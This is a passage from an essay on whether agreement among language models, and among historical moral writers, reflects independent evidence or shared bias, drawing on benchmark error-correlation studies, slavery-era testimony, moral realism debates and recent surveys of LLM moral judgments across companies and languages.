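*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. This result is hard to interpret because surprising events would produce some of the correlation on their own. If three forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three forecasts were too high, even if they were made independently. The human figures also come from earlier research,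 so the people may have faced questions with fewer surprises.

### Why models might choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues' average of 42% could arise without any copying. With nine wrong options per question, pairs of models would match that often if every model, when wrong, chose the same particular option about 64% of the time. We would still need to explain why the models chose that option so often.

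Sometimes the reason for a mistake is unrelated to the subject of the question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine questions from a reading test without the passages they referred to. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Bradley then removed the questions too, leaving only the lists of answers, and for at least one of the three the model still strongly preferred the same option. That preference can't depend on what the question asked, because the question was no longer there. It resembles the pub regulars' habit of talking about a fire at the mill whether or not there is one.

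Models can also be biased toward a position in the list of options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from biases toward particular answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, though it depended mostly on one small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for such biases when comparing GPT-4.1 with several Claude models. It estimates chance agreement by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often the model chose each letter. The models shared some wrong answers that they gave consistently across repeated trials, but they were wrong together on so few questions that the evidence of matching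 beyond chance is weak.

Tempting wrong answers need a different correction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares a pair of models with the other models that got the same question wrong. If most of those also chose Sydney, a match on Sydney is weak evidence of a connection between the pair. This method works well for finding two models with an unusually close connection, but poorly for finding a source that all the models share, because an error they all learned from the same books would also be common among the other models.

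Misleading evidence is another possible cause. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test concerned rulings too recent to be in the models' training data. A model that had learned the earlier law might give an outdated answer, as might a lawyer who had been out of the country. The model's source would have been good evidence until the court changed the law. Other questions referred to a document that the models had not received, so the models had to give whatever answer seemed plausible.

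The supposed mistake may also be correct. Bradley examined results from 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which Goel and colleagues also used. On one question all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. In six of those seven cases, the models had agreed because their answer was right. Either the official answer was wrong or the question had more than one correct option.

Faulty official answers could partly explain why more accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. If the official answer is wrong on 4% of questions, those questions can account for at most a twelfth of the mistakes of a model marked wrong on half the test, but up to half the mistakes of a model marked wrong on only 8%. But Bradley stresses that such questions are exceptional, and they don't explain the Fermi results. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possible errors,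 and removing those questions made little difference.

A shared mistake therefore points to a common cause other than the fact itself, but that cause may be a reliable source rather than a prejudice. When the ferryman's logbook was wrong, nearly everyone who relied on it made the same mistake, which would reveal that they had all read it. The logbook was still good evidence because it was usually right. To judge a source's reliability, we also have to count its correct reports, which the shared-error test leaves out.

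The test can also miss a common source. Callers who all read an alarm that was always right would have no mistakes to share. Chiesa describes a similar problem with copyists who worked from two manuscripts and used each to correct the other. Such a copy may have no visible errors and look like the best surviving witness, even though it derives entirely from the others. Developers who correct a model's known mistakes in post-training could likewise remove the evidence of where its answers came from without making the remaining answers more independent.

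### The need for an answer key

To use the shared-error test, we need a way to tell which reports are mistaken without relying on the witnesses being tested. Editors of manuscripts use grammar, sense and knowledge of the period. In Seneca's satire, for example, the god Janus complains that becoming a god used to be a great thing and is now worth very little. All three manuscripts have a form of "fama", or fame, at this point. Editors change it to "Fabam" because they know that the Faba mime was a Roman byword for something worthless. Nobody could have found this mistake by comparing the manuscripts, because they all contain it.

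Studies of language models also depend on an answer key. We can count how often two models agree without knowing which answers are right, but to calculate their chance agreement for CAPA we need to know how accurate they are. When the key consists of human opinions, shared departures from it are ambiguous. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched various jobs, and treated human ratings as correct, while acknowledging that such judgments are subjective. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction. They may have shared a bias, or the human raters may have had one that the models lacked.

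One of the five Colombian law questions that all 15 models got wrong was about when criminal law begins to protect a life. Manrique and colleagues attribute the failure to contested doctrine. If lawyers disagree about the answer, the models may share a mistake, or the answer key may reflect only one side of the dispute.

Most moral questions are harder still, because there is no statute or court ruling to check the answers against. If five models give the answer that breaking a promise for convenience is wrong, we can call this a shared mistake only if we already know that it isn't wrong. People who used their own moral opinions as the answer key would find an error wherever the models' answers differed from theirs, and would miss any error they shared with the models.

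Many moral questions also take a yes-or-no form, which leaves only one way to be wrong. A matching mistake is then not evidence of a shared source, and we can only check whether witnesses are wrong together unusually often. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) checks this for four models, using 3,000 questions about whether writing systems have particular features. All four were wrong on 172 of them. If their mistakes had been independent and equally common, each model would have had to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many, barely better than tossing a coin. But the paper identified these mistakes by comparing the answers with a database of writing systems, and there is no such database for moral questions.

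Even without an answer key, arbitrary features of the models' moral answers could reveal a common source. If five models all used the same odd story about a borrowed umbrella to illustrate that breaking promises is wrong, they probably learned it from the same place. But we already know that language models learn from much of the same writing. We couldn't use the story to determine whether that writing is right about promises, and we can't use the shared-error test for that either unless we find something else to serve as an answer key.

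## Whether human moral writing records evidence or passes on prejudice

Five models that learned about promises from the same writing can be little more reliable than that writing. How much their agreement counts as evidence therefore depends on how the writers formed their judgments. Some writers described what they had seen and some worked out an argument, but many repeated what everyone around them already thought.

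### What moral writers had to go on

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and published his *Narrative* seven years later. In it he describes watching, as a child, while his master whipped his aunt until her blood dripped to the floor. Douglass reported what he had seen, and his account would have been different if his master had been kind. Other people who escaped wrote about other masters, so their books are separate evidence of what slavery was like.

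Moral writing has also changed minds. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He mainly wanted the prize, but what he read for the essay horrified him, and he spent years collecting sailors' testimony against the slave trade.

Similar judgments appear in traditions that had little or no contact. Confucius in China and the rabbi Hillel in Jerusalem both taught that people should not do to others what they would hate to suffer themselves. *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics* (Klenk, 2021) reports a broader comparison by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who searched records of 60 societies for passages in which people morally judged cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting superiors. In 99.9% of 962 cases, people judged it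 good.

Sixty societies may amount to fewer than sixty independent witnesses, because neighbouring societies borrow one another's customs. People who all think it good to help members of their own group may still disagree about who belongs to it. A slaveholder could have accepted every item on Curry's list, including respect for superiors, which was a favourite theme of the sermons that slaveholders arranged for the people they enslaved.

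### Who wrote and who could not

Most ancient writers who mentioned slavery accepted it. Aristotle defended it in the *Politics* against unnamed opponents who thought it contrary to nature. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's argument to justify subjugating the peoples of the Americas. Sepúlveda adds little to Aristotle under the historians' rule that documents drawn from one source count as one, although a simple count of authors would have shown an impressive consensus.

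Writing can also misrepresent a society's moral views when no writer copies another. Suppose that half of a society's 1,000 adults are free and profit from slavery, and 90% of them approve of it. The other half are enslaved, and all of them condemn it. If everyone wrote, 45% of the writers would approve. If all the free adults wrote but only 10 of the enslaved could, 88% would approve. Several American states made such an imbalance worse by making it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

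People who could speak often had good reason not to speak honestly. Douglass tells of an enslaved man who met his master, Colonel Lloyd, on the road and didn't recognize him, because Lloyd owned so many people that some had never seen him. Lloyd asked the man whether his master treated him well, and the man said no. A few weeks later, Lloyd sold him to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. Douglass adds that enslaved people, when asked, almost always said that they were content and their masters were kind. A traveller would have heard much the same answers on kind and cruel plantations, so those answers had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

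In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill granted that the spread of a custom would be some evidence in its favour if people had tried the alternatives and found them worse. But he argued that no society had tried equality between the sexes, and that men's authority over women arose because men were physically stronger. On his account, the custom would have spread whether or not it was just.

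A moral attitude can outlive the conditions that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attribute this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many white Southerners descended from herders in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violent retaliation discouraged cattle thieves. If this is right, the attitude was passed down to people who no longer had herds to protect.

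When we call the old consensus on slavery a mistake, we rely on our own moral views, and people who had drifted into a different view would call ours a mistake just as confidently. But defenders of slavery and of men's authority also made factual claims that we can show were false without settling any moral question, such as that enslaved people were content or that women could not cope with higher education. These errors don't prove the moral conclusions wrong, but they make the writers' agreement weaker evidence, because people whose interests had distorted their view of the facts were probably no better at judging right and wrong.

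### Does argument lead people to moral truths?

The consensus on slavery eventually reversed, and some philosophers think the reversal is evidence of moral truth. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith pointed out that people once disagreed about slavery, women's rights and democracy as stubbornly as we now disagree about other matters, and that argument helped to end those disputes. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be discovered by reason. If so, we can expect rational and informed people to settle many of today's disputes too.

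Michael Huemer, who also worked on the credibility of witnesses, makes a bolder version of the argument. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he claims that values have become more liberal over the whole of human history because liberalism is objectively correct. He defines liberalism as recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and resisting unjustified coercion.

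Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged but denies that this supports realism. Smith's argument requires that people changed their minds because they recognised that an argument was sound. Hassan thinks they may often have changed their minds for arational reasons, which have nothing to do with rational debate about what is true.

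A good speaker can win people over with a bad argument, and so can an attractive one. Hassan cites an experiment in which young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer from an attractive woman. People may also agree because they are afraid to stand out. In a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that seemed to move, and described the movement to one another. Their descriptions varied widely at first but became more alike, so they converged on a falsehood. Hassan attributes this to fear of dissent, although the participants may also have treated one another's descriptions as evidence.

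Other causes of agreement involve no argument. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Scandinavian nobles who became Christians gained wealth and political security. Later generations may sincerely believe what their ancestors adopted for advantage. People may also want a shared rule without caring much which rule it is, as a football team needs all its players to wear the same colour.

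Scientists also want to impress their colleagues, but we still take their convergence as a sign that they are discovering something. Hassan's answer draws on J. L. Mackie, a philosopher who denied that there are objective moral facts. Scientists who disagree usually agree about what kind of result would settle the matter, whereas people in a moral dispute have no agreed method. This difference is real, but it makes Smith's explanation harder to confirm rather than less likely to be true.

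Realists have a good reply, which is that Hassan's causes are local but the trend is widespread. David Brink observed that people who reflected on practices like slavery almost always moved from approval to disapproval. If ten countries each had a 50% chance of turning against slavery for an unrelated local reason, the chance that all ten would do so is about 1 in 1,000.

That figure assumes that the countries changed independently, and they did not. Brazil outlawed the import of enslaved people in 1850, after British warships had begun seizing slave ships in its harbours. If one powerful country pushed the others, or if all ten were responding to the same growth of trade and cities, a single cause may explain their agreement. That cause could still be shared evidence, since British policy owed something to campaigners like Clarkson. But then the agreement of ten countries would be roughly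 as strong a piece of evidence as the British debate alone, as with the villagers who all read one logbook.

Hassan answers the realists with histories of morality in the style of Friedrich Nietzsche. Nietzsche thought that values like equality and compassion began in the resentment of the weak and spread because they protected most people from the strong. On this account, equality keeps spreading to new areas of life because people keep finding better ways to use it for that protection. Hassan argues that the mere possibility of such an explanation undermines Smith's argument. He doesn't claim that Nietzsche's history is accurate.

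This sets too low a bar for the alternative explanations. If the trend had only a 5% chance of occurring without any moral truths to discover, it could still have a likelihood ratio of up to 20 in favour of realism. Hassan needs arational causes that would probably have produced the trend. He is more convincing when he says that realists must do historical research to show that argument was the main cause.

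Nathan Cofnas has proposed a more specific cause, self-interest and its effects over the long term. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies that this undermines at most one form of realism. If moral truths depended partly on what people have reason to want, for instance, self-interest could lead people towards them.

Huemer also argues that if anti-realists count a lack of convergence as evidence against moral facts, they must count convergence as evidence for them. Hassan rejects this symmetry. Huemer is right about the direction of the evidence, because if an outcome would lower the probability of a hypothesis, its absence must raise it. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose the chance of convergence is 95% if realism is true and 80% if it is false, because trade, conquest and mass media would produce a lot of agreement anyway. If realism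 starts at even odds, convergence raises its probability only to 54%, while a lack of convergence would lower it to 20%.

### When rival theories give the same advice

Hassan's argument is about ordinary people's moral views, and he leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be better evidence. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is correct. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, cites a survey in which 26% of philosophers favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Another 24% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 18% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

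Yet these theories often recommend the same act. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026) ask why this should make us more confident in the advice. They argue that the value of this agreement is harder to explain than most people would think, even if we assume that moral knowledge is possible.

*Looking Back and Ahead*, a book chapter on how moral theories came to agree, suggests that philosophers spent decades adjusting each theory to answer objections from defenders of rival theories, so the theories may not resemble independent witnesses. In an early example, Mill revised Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to allow for two kinds of pleasure, and G. E. Moore later added goods other than pleasure. If philosophers revise a theory whenever it conflicts with a common moral judgment, the theory's agreement with that judgment adds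 very little support. The judgment may still be correct, but then it supports the theories rather than being supported by them.

Agreement between moral theories can be useful even if the theories aren't independent. Suppose someone gives three rival theories a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of being correct, and all three forbid breaking a promise for convenience. She should be at least 90% confident that doing so is wrong, even if she doesn't know which theory is correct. Relying on their agreement protects her from choosing the wrong theory, but not from a mistake that all three share. For example, three theories tested against the opinions of slaveholders could all have wrongly permitted slavery.

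### Can agreement count against moral facts?

In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) argues that if there were mind-independent moral facts, we should expect a great deal of disagreement about them, and that we don't find it. This reverses the usual argument against moral realism, which is that there is too much moral disagreement for there to be moral facts.

He compares morality with science. Most scientific truths are deeply counterintuitive, he says, and people without training are unlikely to believe them. Our untrained ideas about physics feel compelling but are wrong. If moral facts were like that, people around the world would be unlikely to agree about them without study. Easy agreement would then look more like a shared illusion, such as the moon seeming bigger near the horizon, than a discovery.

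A reply on a philosophy blog, also called *The Argument from Agreement* (2020), disputes the comparison. It argues that many truths about the physical world are intuitive, such as that a mug will not fall through a desk, and that physicists depend on everyday physics whenever they read a dial. The reply also objects that realism predicts neither agreement nor disagreement, since realism is only the view that moral facts don't depend on what we think.

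Singh likewise argues that neither agreement nor disagreement is evidence against realism, which is correct about realism in its barest form. But most realists also hold that people can know some moral truths, and whether we should expect agreement on those truths depends on how hard they are to discover. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, defends a form of realism on which ideal agents would agree. He still expects actual cultures to disagree, because individuals and groups develop morally in different ways and rely on different moral models.

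Sauer's argument and the older one cannot both succeed if they measure agreement in the same way, because much disagreement and little disagreement can't both make realism less probable. Some of the evidence fits Sauer's argument, since the behaviour that societies most widely agree on, such as helping relatives and returning favours, also helps groups survive. Evolutionary explanations of morality hold that people came to value such behaviour because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not it was right. Realists often answer with a "third factor". They may argue, for instance, that survival really is good, so a process favouring survival would also have favoured some true moral beliefs.

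Even if agreement about cooperation came entirely from shared bias, moral realism could still be true. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, points out that realists need only some moral truths to be objective. We should likewise expect that moral writing could be good evidence on some questions and prejudice on others.

### Experience, argument and bare verdicts

Moral writing also contains several kinds of material that philosophers have accepted as evidence. Daily Nous' *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness* mentions thought experiments and judgments about particular cases, and singles out intuitions and facts about harm and benefit as especially important.

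Testimony of experience, such as Douglass's account of the whipping, can report what a practice does to people. It comes closest to the case of neighbours at their windows, because different people can suffer the same practice separately and their accounts can correct each other. To show that the practice is wrong, we also need a moral premise, such as that it is wrong to hurt people for profit. In disputes about slavery, many people accepted such a premise for themselves and their neighbours, so testimony about who was suffering and how much could change the conclusion. The main danger is that we hear from too few of the people affected, or that they were too afraid to tell the truth.

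Copying an argument doesn't weaken it. Fifty copies are no better than one, but a reader who can check each step doesn't have to trust the copyists. Agreement adds evidence when it comes from people who wanted to reject the argument, checked it, and found no flaw, as Chad did with Beth's logic. But a reader can check a premise only against what she already believes. Sepúlveda's readers could follow his reasoning perfectly and still accept the premise that some people are natural slaves, because everyone they respected thought so.

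Bare verdicts, such as "slavery is wrong" or "slavery is natural", are the easiest moral writing to copy and the hardest to assess. The reader must judge them by the writer's reliability alone, and usually can't tell whether the writer had thought about the matter. Many writers who give the same verdict may have reached it separately or may have repeated a single source, such as a sermon.

Vague verdicts can make people seem to agree when they don't. Klenk discusses an example by the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a missionary visits a tribe of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use a word that means "good" as a general term of praise, but the missionary applies it to gentle people and the cannibals to people who collect scalps. If both wrote that everyone should try to be good, a reader who counted their sentences would mistakenly record them as agreeing.

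A single page of a slave narrative can report a whipping, make an argument, and close with a remark taken from a popular hymn. The reader can accept that the whipping took place, examine the argument, and give the closing remark little weight. Treating the page as one vote against slavery would throw most of this information away.

### Truths that could not have been otherwise

To work out a likelihood ratio for moral writing, we have to consider what people would have written if a given moral claim had been false. We can do this for many claims. Whether a particular prison is unjust, for example, depends partly on how the guards behave, and they could have behaved differently. But realists usually hold that the most basic moral truths are necessary. On this view, if it is wrong to torture someone purely for fun, it would be wrong however the world had turned out. There is no possible situation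 in which the claim is false, so we can't ask what people would have written in one.

If a moral belief could not have been false, then on the standard theory of conditional statements, asking whether people would have held it even if it had been false can't show whether it reflects evidence or prejudice. The theory counts a conditional as trivially true whenever its "if" clause is impossible. Suppose torture for fun could not have been permissible. It is then trivially true that people would still have condemned it if it had been permissible, and also trivially true that they would have praised it.

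Mathematics has the same problem, yet people learn mathematics from books. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the values of n, up to 257, for which 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. Only a prime value of n can work, which leaves 55 candidates. Mersenne listed eleven, including 67 and 257 by mistake, and left out three that belonged. The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime and never could have been, but a reader in 1700 didn't know that and could sensibly ask how far to trust Mersenne about it.

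She could treat the probabilities as her own degrees of belief. She didn't know whether the number was prime, but she could estimate how likely Mersenne was to list it in each case. Her estimates would describe her own ignorance, not other ways arithmetic might have turned out. We can do the same with moral claims, but two readers may then reach very different ratios from the same books without either being inconsistent. One who thinks that moral reflection usually leads to the truth will say that people are much more likely to condemn torture if it is wrong than if it isn't. Another, who thinks that people only invent reasons for what they already feel, will say they are equally likely to condemn it either way.

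We could instead leave the truths as they are and see how well someone's answers match them across many questions. Of the 12 values that give a prime, Mersenne listed 9, or 75%. Of the 43 that don't, he listed 2, or about 5%. The likelihood ratio for a value being on his list is therefore about 16, which we can calculate without imagining that arithmetic was different.

The ratio depends on which questions we include. Mathematicians before Mersenne had already settled the values up to 19. Above 19, he listed 2 of the 5 correct values and 2 of the 42 incorrect ones, which lowers the ratio to about 8. Similarly, a tradition that is right about murder and theft may have a much worse record on questions that its members found harder or had an interest in getting wrong. We can score Mersenne only because mathematicians have since checked all 55 cases. The approach makes clear what reliability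 would mean for moral questions, but we would need to know the correct answers to measure it.

A third approach looks at why people hold a belief. Osborne (2015), in *Debunking Rationalist Defenses of Common-Sense Ontology*, describes debunking arguments as attempts to show that the facts don't explain why people hold certain beliefs, so that any true ones are true only by accident. Such an argument can work even when the facts could not have been different. A child who answers "56" to every multiplication question is right about 7 × 8, but we should not trust her about 7 × 9. Writers who approved of whatever the powerful were doing would likewise have been right by accident whenever the powerful acted rightly.

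We therefore have to define shared bias about necessary truths over a range of similar questions. A common cause is a shared bias if, across that range, it is no more likely to lead people to a moral judgment when that judgment is true than when it is false. We can't tell from one correct judgment whether a tradition is like Mersenne or like the child.

### If there are no independent moral facts

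An anti-realist can still ask what moral writing is evidence of. The answer depends on the kind of anti-realism, and each kind has its own way of distinguishing evidence from prejudice.

| What moral claims are | What agreement in writing could be evidence of | How the writing could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about independent moral facts (realism) | Which moral claims are true | Custom or self-interest led writers to the same false judgments |
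| Expressions of attitudes | What people approve and disapprove of | Writers hid their attitudes, or other people didn't share them |
| Claims about a group's standards | What the group's standards are | Only an educated minority held the standards that writers describe |
| Claims about what people would endorse on reflection | What they would endorse | Writers lacked information or had never reflected |
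| Claims about independent facts that don't exist | Why people make moral claims | Writers misunderstood their own motives |

All of these views allow that there are facts about people's interests. Enslaved people suffered and wanted to be free whether or not there are moral facts, and Colonel Lloyd's visitors would have been misled about this if they had believed what they heard on his plantation. Much of the testimony in moral writing is therefore still valuable if realism is false. Anti-realism changes only the last step, the inference from how a practice affects people to the conclusion that it is wrong. An anti-realist may say that readers of Douglass came to care about people they had ignored, rather than that they discovered an independent moral fact about slavery.

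Disagreement also means something different if moral judgments are attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who thinks it isn't. For a realist, one of them has a false belief. If their judgments are attitudes, neither is false, but Jane and Eric may want things that cannot both happen. Agreement would then show that they now want compatible things, and it may matter to both of them whether they agreed because of better information or because Eric was tired of arguing.

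Human moral writing seems most informative if morality depends on what people would endorse on reflection, because the writing contains centuries of reflection. But perhaps people would not all endorse the same things. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* describes a model of people who adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Every individual in the model was certain to reach a stable set of views, but the community had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of them. This is also a problem for Smith, who expected fully rational people to agree. If actual readers converge more easily than the people in the model, a shared starting point may be part of the reason.

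An anti-realist also has to decide whether a prejudice can become true by spreading. If "wrong" meant only "against our group's standards", a prejudice that everyone learned from the same books would be correct once it had spread far enough, and Aristotle would have been right about slavery in a city where nobody disagreed with him. The anti-realist can avoid this result by requiring people to endorse a judgment on reflection, but only if their reflection could have led them to reject what they learned from the books.

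## How language models come to agree on moral questions

We can count how often language models give the same moral answers without first settling what moral claims are about. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that models agree on most everyday cases but differ more when they rate how wrong something is or face hard dilemmas. Finding out why they agree is harder, because models from rival companies share other things besides their training text.

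### Agreement on everyday cases

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) used 500 short cases from ETHICS, a public collection of moral questions, and allowed two verdicts on each. Some cases ask whether an action is wrong, and others ask whether an excuse is reasonable or whether someone deserves what he expects. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did three leading commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

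Pairs of these models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for pairs of the people. With three judges and two possible verdicts, the models were therefore unanimous on about 87% of cases and the people on about 82%. Each model matched the majority of the people on 88% or 89% of cases. The models matched that majority most often on whether everyday actions were wrong (91% to 94%) and less often on what people deserve (82% to 88%).

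The models tended to depart from the human majority on the same cases. If they had departed independently, any two of them would both have done so on about 1.3% of cases, but the reported figures imply about 7%. Hard cases explain part of this overlap, because the people were divided on about 18% of cases and models would be more likely to depart from the majority on those even if they had nothing in common. But divided cases could explain the whole 7% only if each model sided with the outvoted person on nearly two-thirds of them, and that rate would itself need explaining.

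These shared departures aren't necessarily mistakes. In one case, a man thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but none of the three commercial models did. The annotators came from a broadly Central European background, and Machidon and colleagues treat their majority view as a point of comparison, not as the truth.

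### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked the judges for reasons. When judges called an everyday action wrong, they could choose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. To measure the overlap between two judges, the researchers divided the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. The overlap averaged 0.69 between two commercial models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. The last figure also includes four smaller models.

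The contrast was sharper for excuses. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says he needn't because he stole the car. Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38% of the time), and the commercial models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%).

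When people gave a principle for these cases, they chose promise-keeping more than any other. Models chose it much less often and chose harm, respect and justice instead. Five models could therefore agree with people that breaking a promise for convenience is wrong, and agree with one another that it is wrong because it is disrespectful.

Machidon and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. But the cases alone can't explain why the models prefer the same reasons, since the human annotators read the same cases and chose different reasons. The models' shared preference probably has a cause that didn't affect these annotators.

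### Where models part

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found clear differences between companies' models when he asked for ratings instead of verdicts. He had 21 models from six companies rate how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 one-sentence scenes, from 0 to 4. The scenes follow moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with ratings from a representative sample of Americans, published in 2015.

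The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but on average they rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. Models from the same company resembled one another, and OpenAI's models, apart from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, formed a separate group.

For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average, in the same general direction. This doesn't show that the companies' models ended up closer to one another, or that the models were getting worse. An abolitionist in 1800 would also have been far from the average. Kirgis cautions that he used few questions and only one human sample. He tested no models newer than mid-2025, so the trend may not have continued.

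*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models from six companies on 27 dilemmas and also found distinct patterns among the companies. The models departed most sharply from public opinion when a dilemma involved self-sacrifice or harm to family. The wording of the prompt, and whether it asked for an explanation, often affected the answers more than the model's design did. The measured amount of agreement therefore depends partly on the prompt.

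Agreement among models can also hide disagreement among people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the share of people who found an action acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. The average gap was 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models, which were the best single models, and 28 for Anthropic's Claude models. On dilemmas that divided people about evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to 34 points, and even the best models often converged on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Autonomy was the value the models mentioned most, making up 22% of the values they mentioned, compared with 5.5% for people.

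In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and models could choose either side of a dilemma, a compromise, or an option that reframed the problem. Models matched people better when people had chosen one of the last two options, usually the compromise, than when they had taken a side. Models and people may identify the same cases as needing a compromise. But a model that tended to choose compromises regardless of the case would also match people well whenever they chose one.

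### Do models flatten cultural differences?

If a model only repeated what people had written in each language, we would expect its verdicts to vary between languages much as opinion varies between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They took 13 questions from two international surveys about whether actions such as divorce or cheating on taxes are ever justifiable. They asked each one ten times in every language the surveys had used, then compared the answers with national averages.

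The model's answers changed with the language but didn't follow national opinion closely, especially outside the West. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, they stayed near the range typical of rich Western democracies. On bribery, tax cheating and similar offences, they were almost completely disapproving in every language, and stricter than those of most populations. On political violence, however, they varied more between countries than people's answers did.

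Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the model was stricter or more lenient than non-Western populations on sex and bioethics. Answers that moved towards Western opinion should usually be more lenient. The study also covers only one fairly small model, so it shows how consistent that model is across languages but can't show whether different models flatten opinion in the same way.

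*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger flattening in five other models. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average variance between countries was 0.075 in survey answers and ranged from 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. But these models were very small by current standards. They also tended to rate the survey topics as justifiable, while people leaned strongly the other way, so the models may not have been able to do the task.

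The same group tested larger models in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025). They found that the scores of many small or old models were unrelated or inversely related to national opinion. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much better, although the researchers had to obtain their scores by a different method. Size alone wasn't enough, since a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored close to zero.

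GPT-4o-mini therefore did well in one study and flattened differences of opinion in another. Both results can be right because the studies asked different questions. Mohammadi and colleagues named countries in their prompts, while Vicario and colleagues asked for a verdict and changed only the language. A model can learn that Swedes and Egyptians disagree about divorce and still give much the same verdict of its own in Swedish and Arabic.

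*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models with native speakers of six languages. On dilemmas that people had judged in their own language, the models scored 0.75 out of 1 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models may have applied English speakers' morals to Hindi speakers' dilemmas, but they may also have been worse at Hindi.

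### The causal network for models

In the network for two language models, arrows run from human moral text to both models, because both are pretrained on it. Post-training is another possible common cause. Many companies use people's ratings to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, and they may hire similar people as raters. If a developer trains the second model on the first one's answers, an arrow also runs directly from the first to the second. The models may also share an architecture, which is the design of the program before any training.

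These causes are hard to separate. The developers and raters learned some of their morals from the same writing that models are pretrained on, so that writing also influences models through post-training. Recent pretraining text also contains some writing by earlier models. If two models agreed more after post-training, we would still have to ask where the people who trained them got their views.

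### What pretraining supplies on its own

A base model has been through pretraining only. Its moral verdicts are hard to find out by asking, because it has learned to continue text and may respond to a question with another question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used internal coherence maximization, a method that needs no human verdicts.

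The method starts by labelling a few cases "true" or "false" at random. It then tries labels for other cases and calculates how well the base model can predict each label from the rest. It mostly keeps changes that improve these predictions, and removes contradictions, such as rating A above B and B above A. The result is the set of labels that fits together best according to the patterns the model learned in pretraining.

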